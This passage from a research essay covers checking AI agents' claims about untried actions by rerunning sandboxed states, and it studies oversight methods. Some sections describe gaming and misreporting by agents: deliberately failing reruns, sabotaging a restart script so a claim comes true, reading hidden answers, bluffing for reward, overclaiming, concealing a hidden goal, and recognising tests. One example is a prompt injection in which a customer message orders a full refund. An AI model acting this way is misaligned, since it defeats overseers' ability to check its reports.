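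*CausalFlow* also gives the model that writes the corrections the right answer, which an overseer usually lacks, although the model is instructed not to use it directly. The full method repaired only 22% of the failures on the web questions, and removing the answer lowered that rate by 21 percentage points. Because the best of three attempts is counted, a correction can also succeed by luck, just as a flaky test can pass if it is repeated enough times.

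According to Canale and Soulis, *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a suspected error, patches that step and replays the run. They note that none of *REFLECT*, *AgenTracer* and *CausalFlow* reports a placebo at the same step, so some of the repaired runs may have recovered by luck.

| Method | Change | What happens next | A positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReplayRCA* | One replacement action | The same agent continues five times, with a placebo | The action makes this agent more likely to succeed |
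| Causal Agent Replay | A new choice at one or more steps | The same agent continues | The outcome depends on chance at or after those steps |
| Naagarajan and Streif | None | A program applies the correct actions to the database | The goal became unreachable at that step |
| *AgenTracer* | An action based on the right answer | The run is replayed | The correction at that step changes the outcome |
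| *CausalFlow* | Up to three corrections of a step | Code runs for programming tasks; a model predicts the rest | At least one correction works, or a model predicts that it would |
| *REFLECT* | A patch for a suspected error | The run is replayed | The result supports the suspected step |

### Repairs and causes

Correcting an action may repair a run even when the original mistake came much earlier, as with the agent that skipped a policy document and later issued a wrong refund. Correcting the refund is enough to repair that run, but an overseer who wants to prevent similar failures needs to know why the refund was wrong.

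In one of Shah's examples, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to follow the instruction, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. Blocking the refund would repair this run, but by then the agent had already decided to follow the instruction. If the overseer only blocks the refund, the agent may obey a later message that asks it to reveal customer data.

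A rerun can also succeed without removing the cause of the original failure. Luan and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents couldn't get the weather records because the text they extracted from the web pages didn't include them. In one rerun, they still had no access to the records and acknowledged relying on general weather patterns, but the checker accepted their answer of 30%, so the rerun counts as a repair.

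To test whether skipping the policy document led to the wrong refund, the overseer can restore the state before the agent skipped it and make the agent read it. The overseer should then check the refund as well as the final result. If the agent now usually issues the right amount without further help, but usually issues the wrong one in the placebo reruns, skipping the document contributed to the error. If the agent reads the document and still issues the wrong amount, the explanation is incomplete, even if correcting the refund itself would have made the run succeed. As with backup causes, this result doesn't rule the document out, because the agent may have had a second reason for choosing the wrong amount.

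## Checking samples of claims and training on the results

An agent may make hundreds of claims about actions it didn't take. A check with twenty continuations costs about 12 dollars by the earlier estimate, so an overseer can't test every claim. The overseer can instead test a random sample to estimate how often the claims are false. If failed checks carry a penalty, sampling can also make the agent's expected penalty for a false claim larger than its expected gain.

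### When honesty pays

Suppose the agent falsely claims that "a restart would not have helped". It gains $g$ if the overseer accepts the claim, perhaps because the overseer then doesn't ask for more work, and loses $L$ if a check exposes the claim. In training, $g$ and $L$ are amounts of reward. The overseer checks each claim with probability $p$. A check exposes a false claim with probability $d$ and wrongly flags a true one as false with probability $f$. Both $d$ and $f$ depend on the number of reruns.

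The expected payoff of a false claim is $(1-pd)g-pdL$. A true claim brings no gain and sometimes a wrongful penalty, so its expected payoff is $-pfL$. Honesty pays when

$$-pfL>(1-pd)g-pdL,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{g}{dg+(d-f)L}.$$

With $g=1$, $L=9$, $d=0.8$ and $f=0.05$, the threshold is $1/7.55$, or about 13%, so checking one claim in seven is enough. If the penalty only equals the gain ($L=1$), the threshold rises to 65%.

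Honest agents can also receive a heavy penalty. If 5% of claims are false, checking 1,000 claims catches 40 false ones and wrongly rejects about 48 true ones. The overseer can repeat each failed check with new reruns and penalise the agent only if both checks fail. If the errors are due to chance, $d$ falls to 0.64 and $f$ to 0.0025. The threshold rises only to 16%, and about 2 of every 34 penalties are then for true claims. The second check doesn't help if a faulty restore corrupts both.

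### What the threshold assumes

The most important assumption is that the agent can't tell which claims the overseer will check. If it can tell some kinds of claim apart, the inequality has to hold for each kind separately. An overseer who checks 20% of all claims but never those about payments has $p=0$ for payments, so the agent benefits from making false claims about them. The overseer should draw the sample after the agent has submitted its claims, using random numbers the agent can't access. If the overseer saves snapshots only in runs it intends to check, and each save causes a noticeable pause, the agent can infer which runs will be checked.

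The value of $d$ must reflect the false claims the agent would actually make, which may be the hardest to expose. For a difference between 80% and 50%, the earlier calculation gave $d=0.07$ with five reruns of each action. With $f=0.05$, the threshold in the example would then be 4, so even checking every claim wouldn't make honesty the more rewarding choice for the agent.

For a claim to be a lie, the agent also has to know that it is false. The penalty is the same for an honest mistake as for a lie, so it may make the agent more careful or just lead it to make fewer claims.

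Finally, the inequality treats the agent as if it compared expected payoffs. This fits training better than deployment, because training makes behaviour that earns more reward more common. A deployed model pays no fine, and it is unclear whether losing permissions would influence it. Training also needs enough examples of false claims being penalised. If the agent makes a false claim in 1% of runs, checking 13% of claims leads to a penalty in only about one run in a thousand.

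### Checking suspicious claims more often

An overseer may want to concentrate on suspicious claims without getting a distorted picture of the rest. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, solve a similar problem when training agents that answer questions by searching for evidence. A predictor first estimates how much each decision contributed to the final score. The method then restores some of the decision points and runs both the chosen action and an alternative to the end. If $c_i$ is the prediction for decision $i$, $q_i$ the probability of checking it, $S_i$ equal to 1 if the check takes place and 0 otherwise, and $D_i$ the difference in score between the two reruns, the corrected estimate is

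$$\hat\Delta_i=c_i+\frac{S_i}{q_i}(D_i-c_i).$$

The same correction can estimate the number of false claims. Suppose a monitoring model reads 1,000 claims and predicts that 40 will fail a check. The overseer checks 100 at random. The monitor predicted 4 failures in this sample, but 9 claims fail. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 claims is $40+(9-4)/0.1=90$ failures. Some of these would be false alarms. If 80% of false claims and 5% of true claims fail the check, the estimated share of false claims is $(0.09-0.05)/(0.8-0.05)$, or about 5%.

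The monitor's errors cancel out on average only if it makes its predictions before the checks, every claim has some chance of being checked, and the overseer records those chances accurately. Very small chances make the estimate unstable, because a claim with a 1% chance of being checked counts 100 times when the overseer checks it.

### Scoring claims about probabilities

"A restart would have had a 70% chance of working" isn't true or false after one rerun, so the overseer needs a score. The Brier score is the squared difference $(q-y)^2$ between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. If the agent believes that the probability is $r$, it expects a score of

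$$r(1-q)^2+(1-r)q^2=(q-r)^2+r(1-r).$$

Only the first term depends on what the agent states, so the agent does best by stating its real belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. An agent that believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it says so, 0.25 if it says 50% and about 0.27 if it says 95%, where lower is better. A rule that rewarded the agent in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual outcome would encourage exaggeration. With a reward equal to that probability, the same agent would expect 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%, where higher is better.

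When there are several reruns, the overseer averages the scores. If 7 of 10 continuations succeed, a stated probability of 90% scores 0.25 and one of 70% scores 0.21. If the agent claims that the restart would have been *better*, it should state one probability for the restart and another for repeating its own action, and the overseer should score both.

Checking confident claims more often can undo the incentive to be honest. Suppose the overseer checks every claim made with more than 80% confidence but only a tenth of the others. An agent that is 90% confident expects a loss of 0.09 if it reports 90%, but only about 0.01 if it reports 79%. Dividing each score by the probability that the claim would be checked removes the advantage of understating confidence.

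A proper score also rewards an agent for stating the probability that the checker will report success, which may differ from the probability of real success. If the checker rejects one in ten correct results and never accepts a wrong one, an agent that believes the chance of real success is 70% gets the best expected score by saying 63%.

### Claims that avoid the check

If the overseer penalises only checkable claims, the agent has a reason to make fewer of them. At the 13% threshold, a truthful agent receives an average penalty of about 0.06 per claim from false alarms, which it can avoid by making no claims. Under the Brier score, a precise claim with an honest probability of 70% has an expected loss of 0.21, while a vague claim such as "another approach would have carried risks" has no loss because it can't be scored. Training on such scores could make an agent vague even if it never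 said anything false. It could also lead the agent to fill its reports with safe claims that improve its average score, such as "restarting the service would not have deleted the project".

Comparing the agent with another forecaster reduces both problems. Let a second model read the transcript and state a probability $b$, and pay the agent

$$(b-y)^2-(q-y)^2.$$

An agent that reports its belief $r$ has an expected reward of $(b-r)^2$. This is never negative, so an honest forecast is never worse in expectation than making no forecast. If the second model's forecast is 40% and the agent's is 70%, the expected reward is 0.09. Trivial claims earn almost nothing. For example, if the forecasts are 99% and 99.9%, the expected reward is less than 0.0001.

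The overseer can also choose the questions itself. After a run, it picks a step at random, names an alternative to the action taken, and asks the agent how likely success was after each of the two actions. The agent shouldn't supply the alternative, because it could pick one that is obviously worse than its own choice. Meng and colleagues go further and choose the alternative using only what was known before the decision, without looking at the action the agent took. They show that an alternative chosen after seeing that action can make a bad decision look good.

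Some claims will remain uncheckable. For these, $p=0$, so a false claim benefits whoever makes it whenever $g$ is positive. The overseer should therefore give these claims no influence on decisions, for instance by not accepting "nothing else would have worked" as a reason to close a task. The drawback is that true explanations that no program can check, such as why users would prefer a design, also lose their influence. The overseer could check a few of them by other means, such as asking users.

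There is little evidence on how strongly agents would avoid checks. One result from Meng and colleagues, whose training penalised unsupported claims in final answers, is at least consistent with avoidance. In long answers, 83.4% of their agent's citations supported the attached claims, compared with 81.2% for C3, another training method. But their agent's citations covered less of what it said, 73.5% compared with 75.5% for C3. These differences are small, and the two methods also differ in other ways.

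### Was the step needed?

Researchers already use reruns to train agents, though mainly to make them better at their tasks. A reward for the final result doesn't show which steps contributed to it. GRPO, a widely used training method, runs a task several times from the start and gives every step in a run the same credit, based on how that run's result compares with the group's average. It therefore also reinforces any pointless steps in a successful run.

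Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, test whether each step of a successful run was needed:

1. Remove the step, along with any later steps that become impossible without it.
2. Replay the remaining recorded actions from the start, without the model.
3. If the task still succeeds, mark the removed steps as redundant and leave them out of later tests. Otherwise, mark the step as necessary.

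In one case from ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It goes to two drawers and opens them, finds no knife, takes one from the countertop, washes it and carries it to the table. The four drawer steps are redundant, and the other six are necessary. The training reward falls as the share of redundant steps rises.

This test replays a fixed script, so it doesn't show whether the *agent* could have done without the step. The agent learned from searching the drawers that the knife wasn't there. The replay doesn't need that information, because the recorded actions already go to the right place. Wen and colleagues recognise this problem for actions that only gather information, such as examining an object, and count all of them as necessary. But opening a drawer changes the environment, so their method tests whether that step was necessary.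 Testing an agent's claim that it "had to search the drawers" would require a live continuation instead.

Wen and colleagues also edit past runs, for instance by removing redundant steps, and train on the result. The edited runs contributed more to the improvement than the credit for single steps did. Training took about 1.5 times as long as with GRPO and required an environment where the same actions always produce the same results.

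### Keeping alternatives that passed a test

*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that stores corrections to failed actions without changing the language model. After a failure, the system proposes up to four small edits, reruns the action with each edit from a copy of the original state, and scores the results with a test suite, a proof checker or a similar program. It stores an edit only if the score improves by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, a database query for people aged "at least 18" wrongly uses `age > 18`. The system tests `age >= 18` and stores the correction for requests that include the boundary. A small selector, trained by reinforcement learning, later decides whether to show the model a stored correction.

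Pu and colleagues tested two standard agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion, with the model gpt-oss-120b. The memory raised scores on all 12 benchmarks with both designs, by an average of 12.6 points. In a comparison on four of the six subject areas, it raised scores by 18.5 points for ReAct and 8.2 for Reflexion. Storing the same kind of advice without testing it gave gains of 5.2 and 2.1 points, and testing alternatives without keeping them for later tasks gave 7.1 and 3.4.

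This supports testing advice before reusing it, but the benchmark scores may be noisy. Generating extra candidate solutions for each task lowered the coding score with ReAct from 48.7 to 38.1, when one would expect it to help or at least do little harm.

A correction that passed its test can still be wrong in another situation. Pu and colleagues gave the agent new tasks, such as a request for people "strictly above" 18, that looked like old ones but required a different answer. Memory made the outcome worse in 11.8% of cases, and in 34.2% when they removed the stored conditions. Similarly, an agent's claim that passed a rerun in one state may be false in a similar-looking one.

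### Branching during training

Tree-based reinforcement learning restores states in the middle of a run and tries several actions from each. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with one complete run and picks the steps where the model was least certain of its choice. It samples alternative actions at each of these steps and lets the agent finish the run from there. The credit for an action is its result minus the average result of the other actions from the same state. If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and two of four branches succeed, each successful action gets $1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$ and each failed one gets $0-\tfrac23=-\tfrac23$.

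All branches share the same past, so good or bad luck before the branching point doesn't affect the comparison. He et al. prove that this lowers the variance of the credit, and they measured about half as much variation in the training updates as with GRPO. Taking snapshots increased the running time by 0.6% to 4.2%. The proof assumes that restored states behave like the originals, an assumption they don't report testing. On software tasks, their snapshots cover only the container's files.

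The credit assigned to a single action is still noisy. In one case described by Li and colleagues, an agent's edit failed a test because of a typo in an error message, and an alternative passed because it happened to use the right text. Training can average such accidents over thousands of comparisons, but an overseer judging one claim can't.

Other systems differ mainly in where they branch and what they restore. *SPROUT* (2026) resumes failed coding attempts from earlier steps, restores both the agent's context and the environment, and lets the model under training choose where to branch. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), which combines tree search with training in simulators, also saves the position of the environment's random-number generator.

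The table gives results for three methods, all using the older model Qwen2.5-7B. Meng and colleagues define success as a correct answer with complete supporting evidence.

| Method | Benchmark | Success | GRPO in the same study | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TrajEvolve* | ALFWorld | 95.3% | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| *TrajEvolve* | WebShop (simulated shopping) | 82.0% | 65.9% | 76.0% |
| *Branching Policy Optimization* | ALFWorld | 66.4% | 60.5% | 61.2% |
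| *Branching Policy Optimization* | SWE-bench Verified | 29.8% | 24.0% | 25.1% |
| Meng and colleagues | HotpotQA | 56.7% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| Meng and colleagues | MuSiQue | 36.8% | 29.5% | 35.9% |

Each method did best in its own study, but GRPO's scores in the two ALFWorld studies differ by 27 points, even though both used the same base model. The set-ups must differ in ways that affect scores more than the choice of training method does, so the table can't show which method is best.

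### Predicting the alternative instead

In *Look Back*, when Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) have a model that can predict the outcome of an alternative action, they use its prediction during training instead of executing the action. An ordinary world model predicts what will happen next from the current state and an action. Theirs also receives what actually happened, and predicts how the outcome would have differed under another action if the chance events had been the same.

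In one test problem, the agent sees a number $c$ and chooses a number $a$. The environment adds random noise $u$, and the reward falls by the squared distance between $c$ and $a+u$. On average, the best choice is $a=c$. Suppose $c=3$, the agent chooses 5, and $a+u$ comes out as 3. The noise must have been −2. If the agent had chosen 3, the same noise would have made the sum 1, and the reward would have been 4 lower. So 5 was the better choice in that run, but only by luck. Training compares many runs, so the luck averages out.

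Kim and colleagues also used Chrome's Dinosaur Game, in which a player jumps over or ducks under random obstacles. They trained a model to generate the next image, worked backwards from a real image to the noise that would have produced it, and generated the image again from that noise with a different action. The obstacles mostly stayed the same in the new image.

| Source of the alternative outcomes | Collisions per obstacle |
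|---|---|
| Real simulator, same randomness | 3.3% |
| Prediction from what happened, same randomness | 3.8% |
| Real simulator, new randomness | 7.3% |
| Ordinary world model, new randomness | 7.9% |

These are averages over fifteen training runs. With new randomness, the standard deviation was about 14 percentage points, so a few failed training runs may account for much of the gap.

A prediction can be good enough for training but unreliable for checking a claim. Kim and colleagues prove that their training signal is correct on average if the predictions are exact, the environment's noise doesn't depend on the agent and the agent's own choices use fresh randomness. The result holds for any causal model that gives the right probabilities for what happens next, but two such models can disagree about what would have happened in one particular run, as the two sampling methods did in the earlier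 example. An overseer judging a claim about that run needs to know which model is right, even though the training signal is correct on average with either. *OPTS-TTPO* runs its alternatives and resumes the saved random stream, so its outcomes come from the simulator itself.

### Better work and truer reports

All of these methods reward agents for completing tasks. An agent can get better at fixing software while its statements about untried fixes stay as unreliable as before, so success rates are weak evidence of honesty.

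Training could even make explanations less faithful. When Wen and colleagues edit a run, they set the action first and ask the model to write only the reasoning that leads to it. The model then trains on reasoning that didn't produce the action. They do this to keep the edited runs coherent, and don't test whether it affects how the model explains its own decisions.

Meng and colleagues come closer to measuring truthful reports. They removed a passage giving a museum founder's birthplace and asked for the birthplace again. An agent trained with a comparison method still named the city, while their agent said that the evidence didn't give it. Across four kinds of edit that changed what the evidence supported, their agent responded correctly in 69% of cases, against 64% for the comparison. Their agent also made logical errors. For example, when told that not all six sensors had passed a test,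 it concluded that some had. However, these tests concern claims about documents rather than untried actions.

A brief literature search found no experiment that scores an agent's own claims about untried actions by running those actions, though one may exist. The closest is *ReplayRCA*, where Canale and Soulis run replacement actions that other models propose. This method rewards a model for finding an action that helps, which it could do well without knowing how likely the action was to work.

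A direct experiment would need only small changes. Before any rerun, the agent that failed would state its probability of success after its own action and after a given replacement action. Researchers would then use Brier scores to compare these probabilities with the outcomes of the reruns. Repeating this before and after training, and reporting task success separately, would show whether training had improved the agent's claims as well as its task performance.

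Asking an agent to review its own claims is probably not an adequate substitute for rerunning the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study that placed identical wrong claims about maths and logic either in a model's own reasoning or in messages from users, tools or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they appeared in those messages.

### Learning the quirks of the sandbox

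Training on reruns rewards whatever works in the sandbox. If no scheduled job ever recreates a lock file there, an agent may learn that deleting lock files is always safe. Its claims would pass every rerun and still be wrong on a real server. The checker has limitations too, and Pu and colleagues note that comparing a query with a reference result may cover only one input. Errors in the checker can also undo the benefit of reruns. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the checker's labels, success on MuSiQue fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, about the same as with a simpler method that also used reruns.

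An agent under training could also exploit the check itself. The following three ways are possibilities, not behaviour that these studies observed.

- **Reading the answer.** The agent looks for the tests or expected results. Meng and colleagues keep the correct answers in a separate evaluator and penalise attempts to read its reserved fields. Separation is the safer of the two, since a penalty works only when the overseer detects the attempt.
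- **Failing on purpose.** If the agent recognises a rerun, perhaps from a jump in the clock or a command it wouldn't have written, it can fail deliberately after the replacement action and so confirm that the restart "would not have helped". Letting a different agent continue from the same state can expose this. If the second agent succeeds easily, the overseer should examine the first agent's continuation.
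- **Making the claim true.** At step 5, the agent could damage the script that restarts the service. Its claim at step 12 that a restart wouldn't have worked would then be correct. The overseer can restore the state before step 5 and test the restart there, or ask the agent to forecast outcomes in runs by other agents, whose environments it couldn't alter.

Varying the clock, file names, delays and background jobs makes the checker's quirks harder for the agent to learn. The overseer should also keep some environments and a second checker out of training. If the agent's claims become more accurate under the training checker but not under the second one, the agent has probably learned to predict the training checker's quirks.

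## Applying the results where nothing can be rerun

An agent that negotiates a contract may report that the supplier "would have walked away" from a lower offer. No snapshot contains the supplier, so the overseer can't go back and make that offer. Reruns of other tasks could still help. An overseer who has compared a judge's verdicts with the results of reruns knows roughly how often that judge is wrong. An agent whose claims keep failing in the sandbox deserves less trust in a negotiation. An agent trained to report accurately on tasks where reruns can expose false claims might also report accurately on other tasks.

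The objection to this method is that it only works on tasks that can be reset, where overseers needed the least help. A rerun requires a program that can check the outcome, and an overseer who has one already knows whether the agent succeeded. Nobody has such a program for a negotiation, and an agent's honesty about debugging may not carry over to one.

Resettable tasks are harder than the objection implies. Knowing that a run failed doesn't tell the overseer what would have saved it. Canale and Soulis calculated that even if someone had picked whichever of the 13 models' replacements worked best for each failure in *ReplayRCA*, the agents would have succeeded in only 72.3% of continuations. But the objection is right that the need is greater where nothing can be rerun, so much depends on which results from resettable tasks carry over.

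### Agents that overclaim

Models differ widely in how often their reports claim too much. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific agents, overclaiming appeared in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. The rate was 9.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 32.6% for Claude Opus 5, although their overall scores were only 0.16 points apart. An overseer therefore has to measure the accuracy of an agent's reports separately from the quality of its work.

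An overseer can use resettable tasks to compare how often agents make false claims about untried actions. If two agents' rates differed as much as these two rates, checking about 49 claims from each agent would give the overseer an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming every check was correct. At 12 dollars a check, this would cost almost 1,200 dollars.

The result would rank the agents only for the kind of work the overseer sampled. An agent may be careful about code, because tests have often exposed its false claims in training, but careless about everything else. *K-Bench* covers only scientific work, so it can't show whether overclaiming in one field predicts overclaiming in another.

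### Does accurate reporting carry over?

The most encouraging experiment is in *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, now an old model, on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted it when the user asked whether the answer was true, and in the other half it gave the right answer and confirmed it. They then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns with a second goal, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, and told it to keep that goal confidential.

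The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal when asked afterwards. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of runs without one. Further questions revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. Questions about whether the model had caused harm worked less well, partly because some of the goals weren't obviously harmful.

Training on simple, checkable admissions did transfer to a very different setting. But each hidden goal was in the model's instructions, so an honest answer only had to repeat it. A claim about an untried action also requires the agent to work out what would have happened, which this training didn't teach. The training also didn't make the model less likely to pursue the hidden goals.

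Other researchers have trained models to state their confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In *CALIBER* (2026), training on mathematics also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, though errors remained. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a companion model that estimates another model's confidence, and what it learned on mathematics also transferred to factual questions. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) includes an experiment closer to agents' work, in which a confidence estimator was trained on seven sets of questions and then tested on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks not used in its training. It gave the best calibration of the methods compared. Transfer worked best between tasks that require similar thinking.

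In all these studies, the researchers also knew the right answers in the new setting, because they needed them to score the results. The experiments therefore show transfer from one kind of checkable task to another, and applying the findings to a negotiation is an extrapolation.

Skills learned on tasks with checkable answers carry over only partly to open-ended ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. Training on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, raised the model's score on a test of open-ended conversation from 4.3 to 29.9. Training on chat prompts, with a reward model trained on human preferences, raised it to 61.2 and improved mathematics about as much as the mathematics training did. The checkable training therefore produced less than half the gain in conversation. The test measures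 the quality of answers rather than their honesty, so it is only a loose guide to how well training in accurate reporting would transfer.

Checkable rewards can even teach a model to bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked small models whether a program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which earned a reward $r$ if a check confirmed it. Or it could answer "correct", which earned a smaller reward $b$ without any check. If the model finds a working input with probability $p$, the honest answer on a buggy program pays better on average when

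$$pr>b.$$

One of the models started with $p=0.735$, so $r$ had to be at least 1.36 times $b$. The rule that $pr$ must be at least $b$ predicted the results fairly well. Across two code models, logic puzzles and school mathematics, the model ended up almost always bluffing in many runs with $pr$ below $b$, but in none with $pr$ above $b$. Some runs slightly below the threshold recovered because the model got better at finding proof during training.

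Raising the reward for finding bugs much further caused the opposite error. With $pr$ at three times $b$, the code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In one set of logic puzzles, the model learned to stop giving the right answer, though a simple classifier could still recover it from the model's internal activations.

An agent faces a similar choice if claims such as "the customer would have objected" earn credit without being checked. This is another reason to give no credit for claims that can't be checked. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only proven answers in the logic puzzles, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. But both answers could be proved in those puzzles, which isn't true of most reports.

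There is also a theoretical objection. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes), and argues that rewarding true answers in training may still produce an agent that is dishonest in other situations. For instance, an agent could learn to state whatever a rerun would confirm, which looks the same as honesty in the sandbox. In a negotiation, where no rerun is possible, the agent might instead state whatever the overseer is likely to accept.

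An overseer can test whether accuracy transfers before relying on it. After training the agent on claims about code, the overseer checks its claims by rerunning a very different resettable environment, such as a simulated back office, and never trains on those reruns. If the claims there are no more accurate than before the training, there is little reason to expect improvement in negotiations. If they are more accurate, transfer to negotiations is more plausible but still unproven.

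### Measuring a judge's error rate

Where nothing can be rerun, someone has to judge claims from the transcript. Model judges make many mistakes at this kind of work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise when leading models checked detailed criteria in research and coding tasks, and taking a majority vote helped less with each extra vote. Resettable tasks let the overseer measure a judge's errors:

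1. Draw a random sample of claims from resettable work.
2. Have the judge accept or reject each claim from the transcript alone.
3. Rerun the environment to find out which claims were true.
4. Calculate the share of true claims the judge accepted, $q_1$, and the share of false claims it rejected, $q_0$.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.7$ as example values. With these values, the judge's overall accuracy depends on the proportion of claims that are true.

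| True claims | Claims accepted | Judge's accuracy | False claims among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 88% | 4% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 42% | 74% | 57% |

An overseer who measured an accuracy of 80% in the sandbox and then applied the judge to an agent that is usually wrong would accept more false claims than true ones. The overseer can correct for this change in the same way as for false alarms in sampled checks. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of the new claims, the estimated share of true claims is

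$$\theta=\frac{a+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}.$$

With $a=0.42$, this gives $0.12/0.6=0.2$, which is right.

The correction fails if the new claims are also harder to judge. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of false claims about the next step but only 30% of false claims about later consequences. In the sandbox, 80% of the false claims are about the next step, so

$$q_0=0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.3=0.7.$$

In the new work, only 20% of the false claims are about the next step, and $q_0$ falls to 0.4. If 80% of the new claims are true, the judge accepts

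$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.6=0.84$$

of them. The correction with the old value of $q_0$ gives $0.54/0.6=0.9$. The overseer would conclude that 10% of the claims are false when the real figure is 20%.

Measuring $q_0$ separately for each kind of claim solves this problem if the overseer knows the new mix. It doesn't help with kinds of claim that never occur in the sandbox. For example, rerunning a container can't measure how often a judge is wrong about what a supplier would have done.

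The judge's error rates also depend on which model's claims it reads. It may, for instance, accept more false claims from a more fluent agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to several models, because even moderate differences in those rates can distort the estimates, especially comparisons between models.

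Training can make this worse if the judge's verdicts are the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that exploited stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. The judge's error rate from before such training no longer applies, so the overseer has to measure it again afterwards.

Testing the judge directly on negotiations, with experts' opinions as the right answers, can make it look more accurate than it is. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) is a meta-analysis of programs that detect lies from what people say or write. Only 36 of the reports it covers, about 12%, used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Unverifiable labels may inflate measured accuracy by an estimated 5.7 percentage points. Reruns give the overseer labels that don't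 depend on opinion, even if they come from a narrower set of cases.

### What the sandbox leaves out

Canale and Soulis tell the agents in *ReplayRCA* that "nobody will answer questions". In a real shop, an agent unsure about a refund could ask a manager, and the customer could dispute the amount. The environment can't test claims like "asking the manager would have prevented the mistake". An agent's work can also affect the rest of an organisation. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) give the example of a bank whose automated loan approval creates security or compliance risks in its other processes.

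A simplified payment service in a sandbox may accept every refund that has a valid order number, while the real service might hold thirty refunds sent within a minute for a fraud review. The claim that "issuing them all at once would have been faster" would then be true in the sandbox but false for the real service.

A rerun can miss effects that appear after it ends. In the lock-file case, a restart might make the tests pass within a minute, but a nightly backup could create the same lock again. The rerun ends before the backup runs, so the restart looks like a success. The overseer can leave the environment running with its clock sped up to see whether the lock returns, but this wouldn't show whether customers lose patience after a month of slow service.

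A rerun can miss harms that its checker doesn't measure. Suppose the service in the lock-file case holds 200 new orders in memory that it hasn't yet written to disk. The restart clears the lock but deletes the orders. All the tests pass, so the rerun contradicts the agent's claim that a restart "would not have helped". The claim was wrong about the tests, but anyone who restarted the real service because of this result would lose the orders.

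The checker in *ReplayRCA* could miss damage too. It compares refunds, cancellations, net changes in stock and required e-mails with the expected result, but Canale and Soulis mention no rule against additional e-mails. An agent could send the required e-mail to the right customer, then send the same personal details to another customer with the same name, and apparently still pass. Developers' own tests have similar gaps. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests concerned security, performance or similar requirements.

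The overseer can look for damage the checker doesn't measure by comparing the whole final state after the restart with the whole final state after the placebo. In the lock-file case, a list of pending orders would show the loss. Someone still has to decide which differences matter.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that knows it is being tested may report more carefully, or take risks because it expects no consequences. In both cases, its behaviour in the sandbox does not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

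Later studies found much higher rates in other models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. The two increases aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and tests. These rates are also only lower limits on how often a model recognises a test, since it may do so without writing this down.

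*EvalDetectBench* therefore asks models directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and had 12 models classify them. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the three closed model families, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

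When asked about the motive behind a set of SWE-bench coding tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never classified the transcripts as tests, but it usually did when asked where the same transcripts came from. An overseer who asked only about the motive would wrongly conclude that the tasks pass for real work.

Models hold some of this information internally even when they aren't asked for it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier reading internal activations distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, and *EvalDetectBench* didn't measure whether models did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, separates detecting a test from acting differently because of it. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks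 can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was involved.

*ReplayRCA* tells its agents in their instructions that a program will check their work, so its error rates are those of agents that expect a check.

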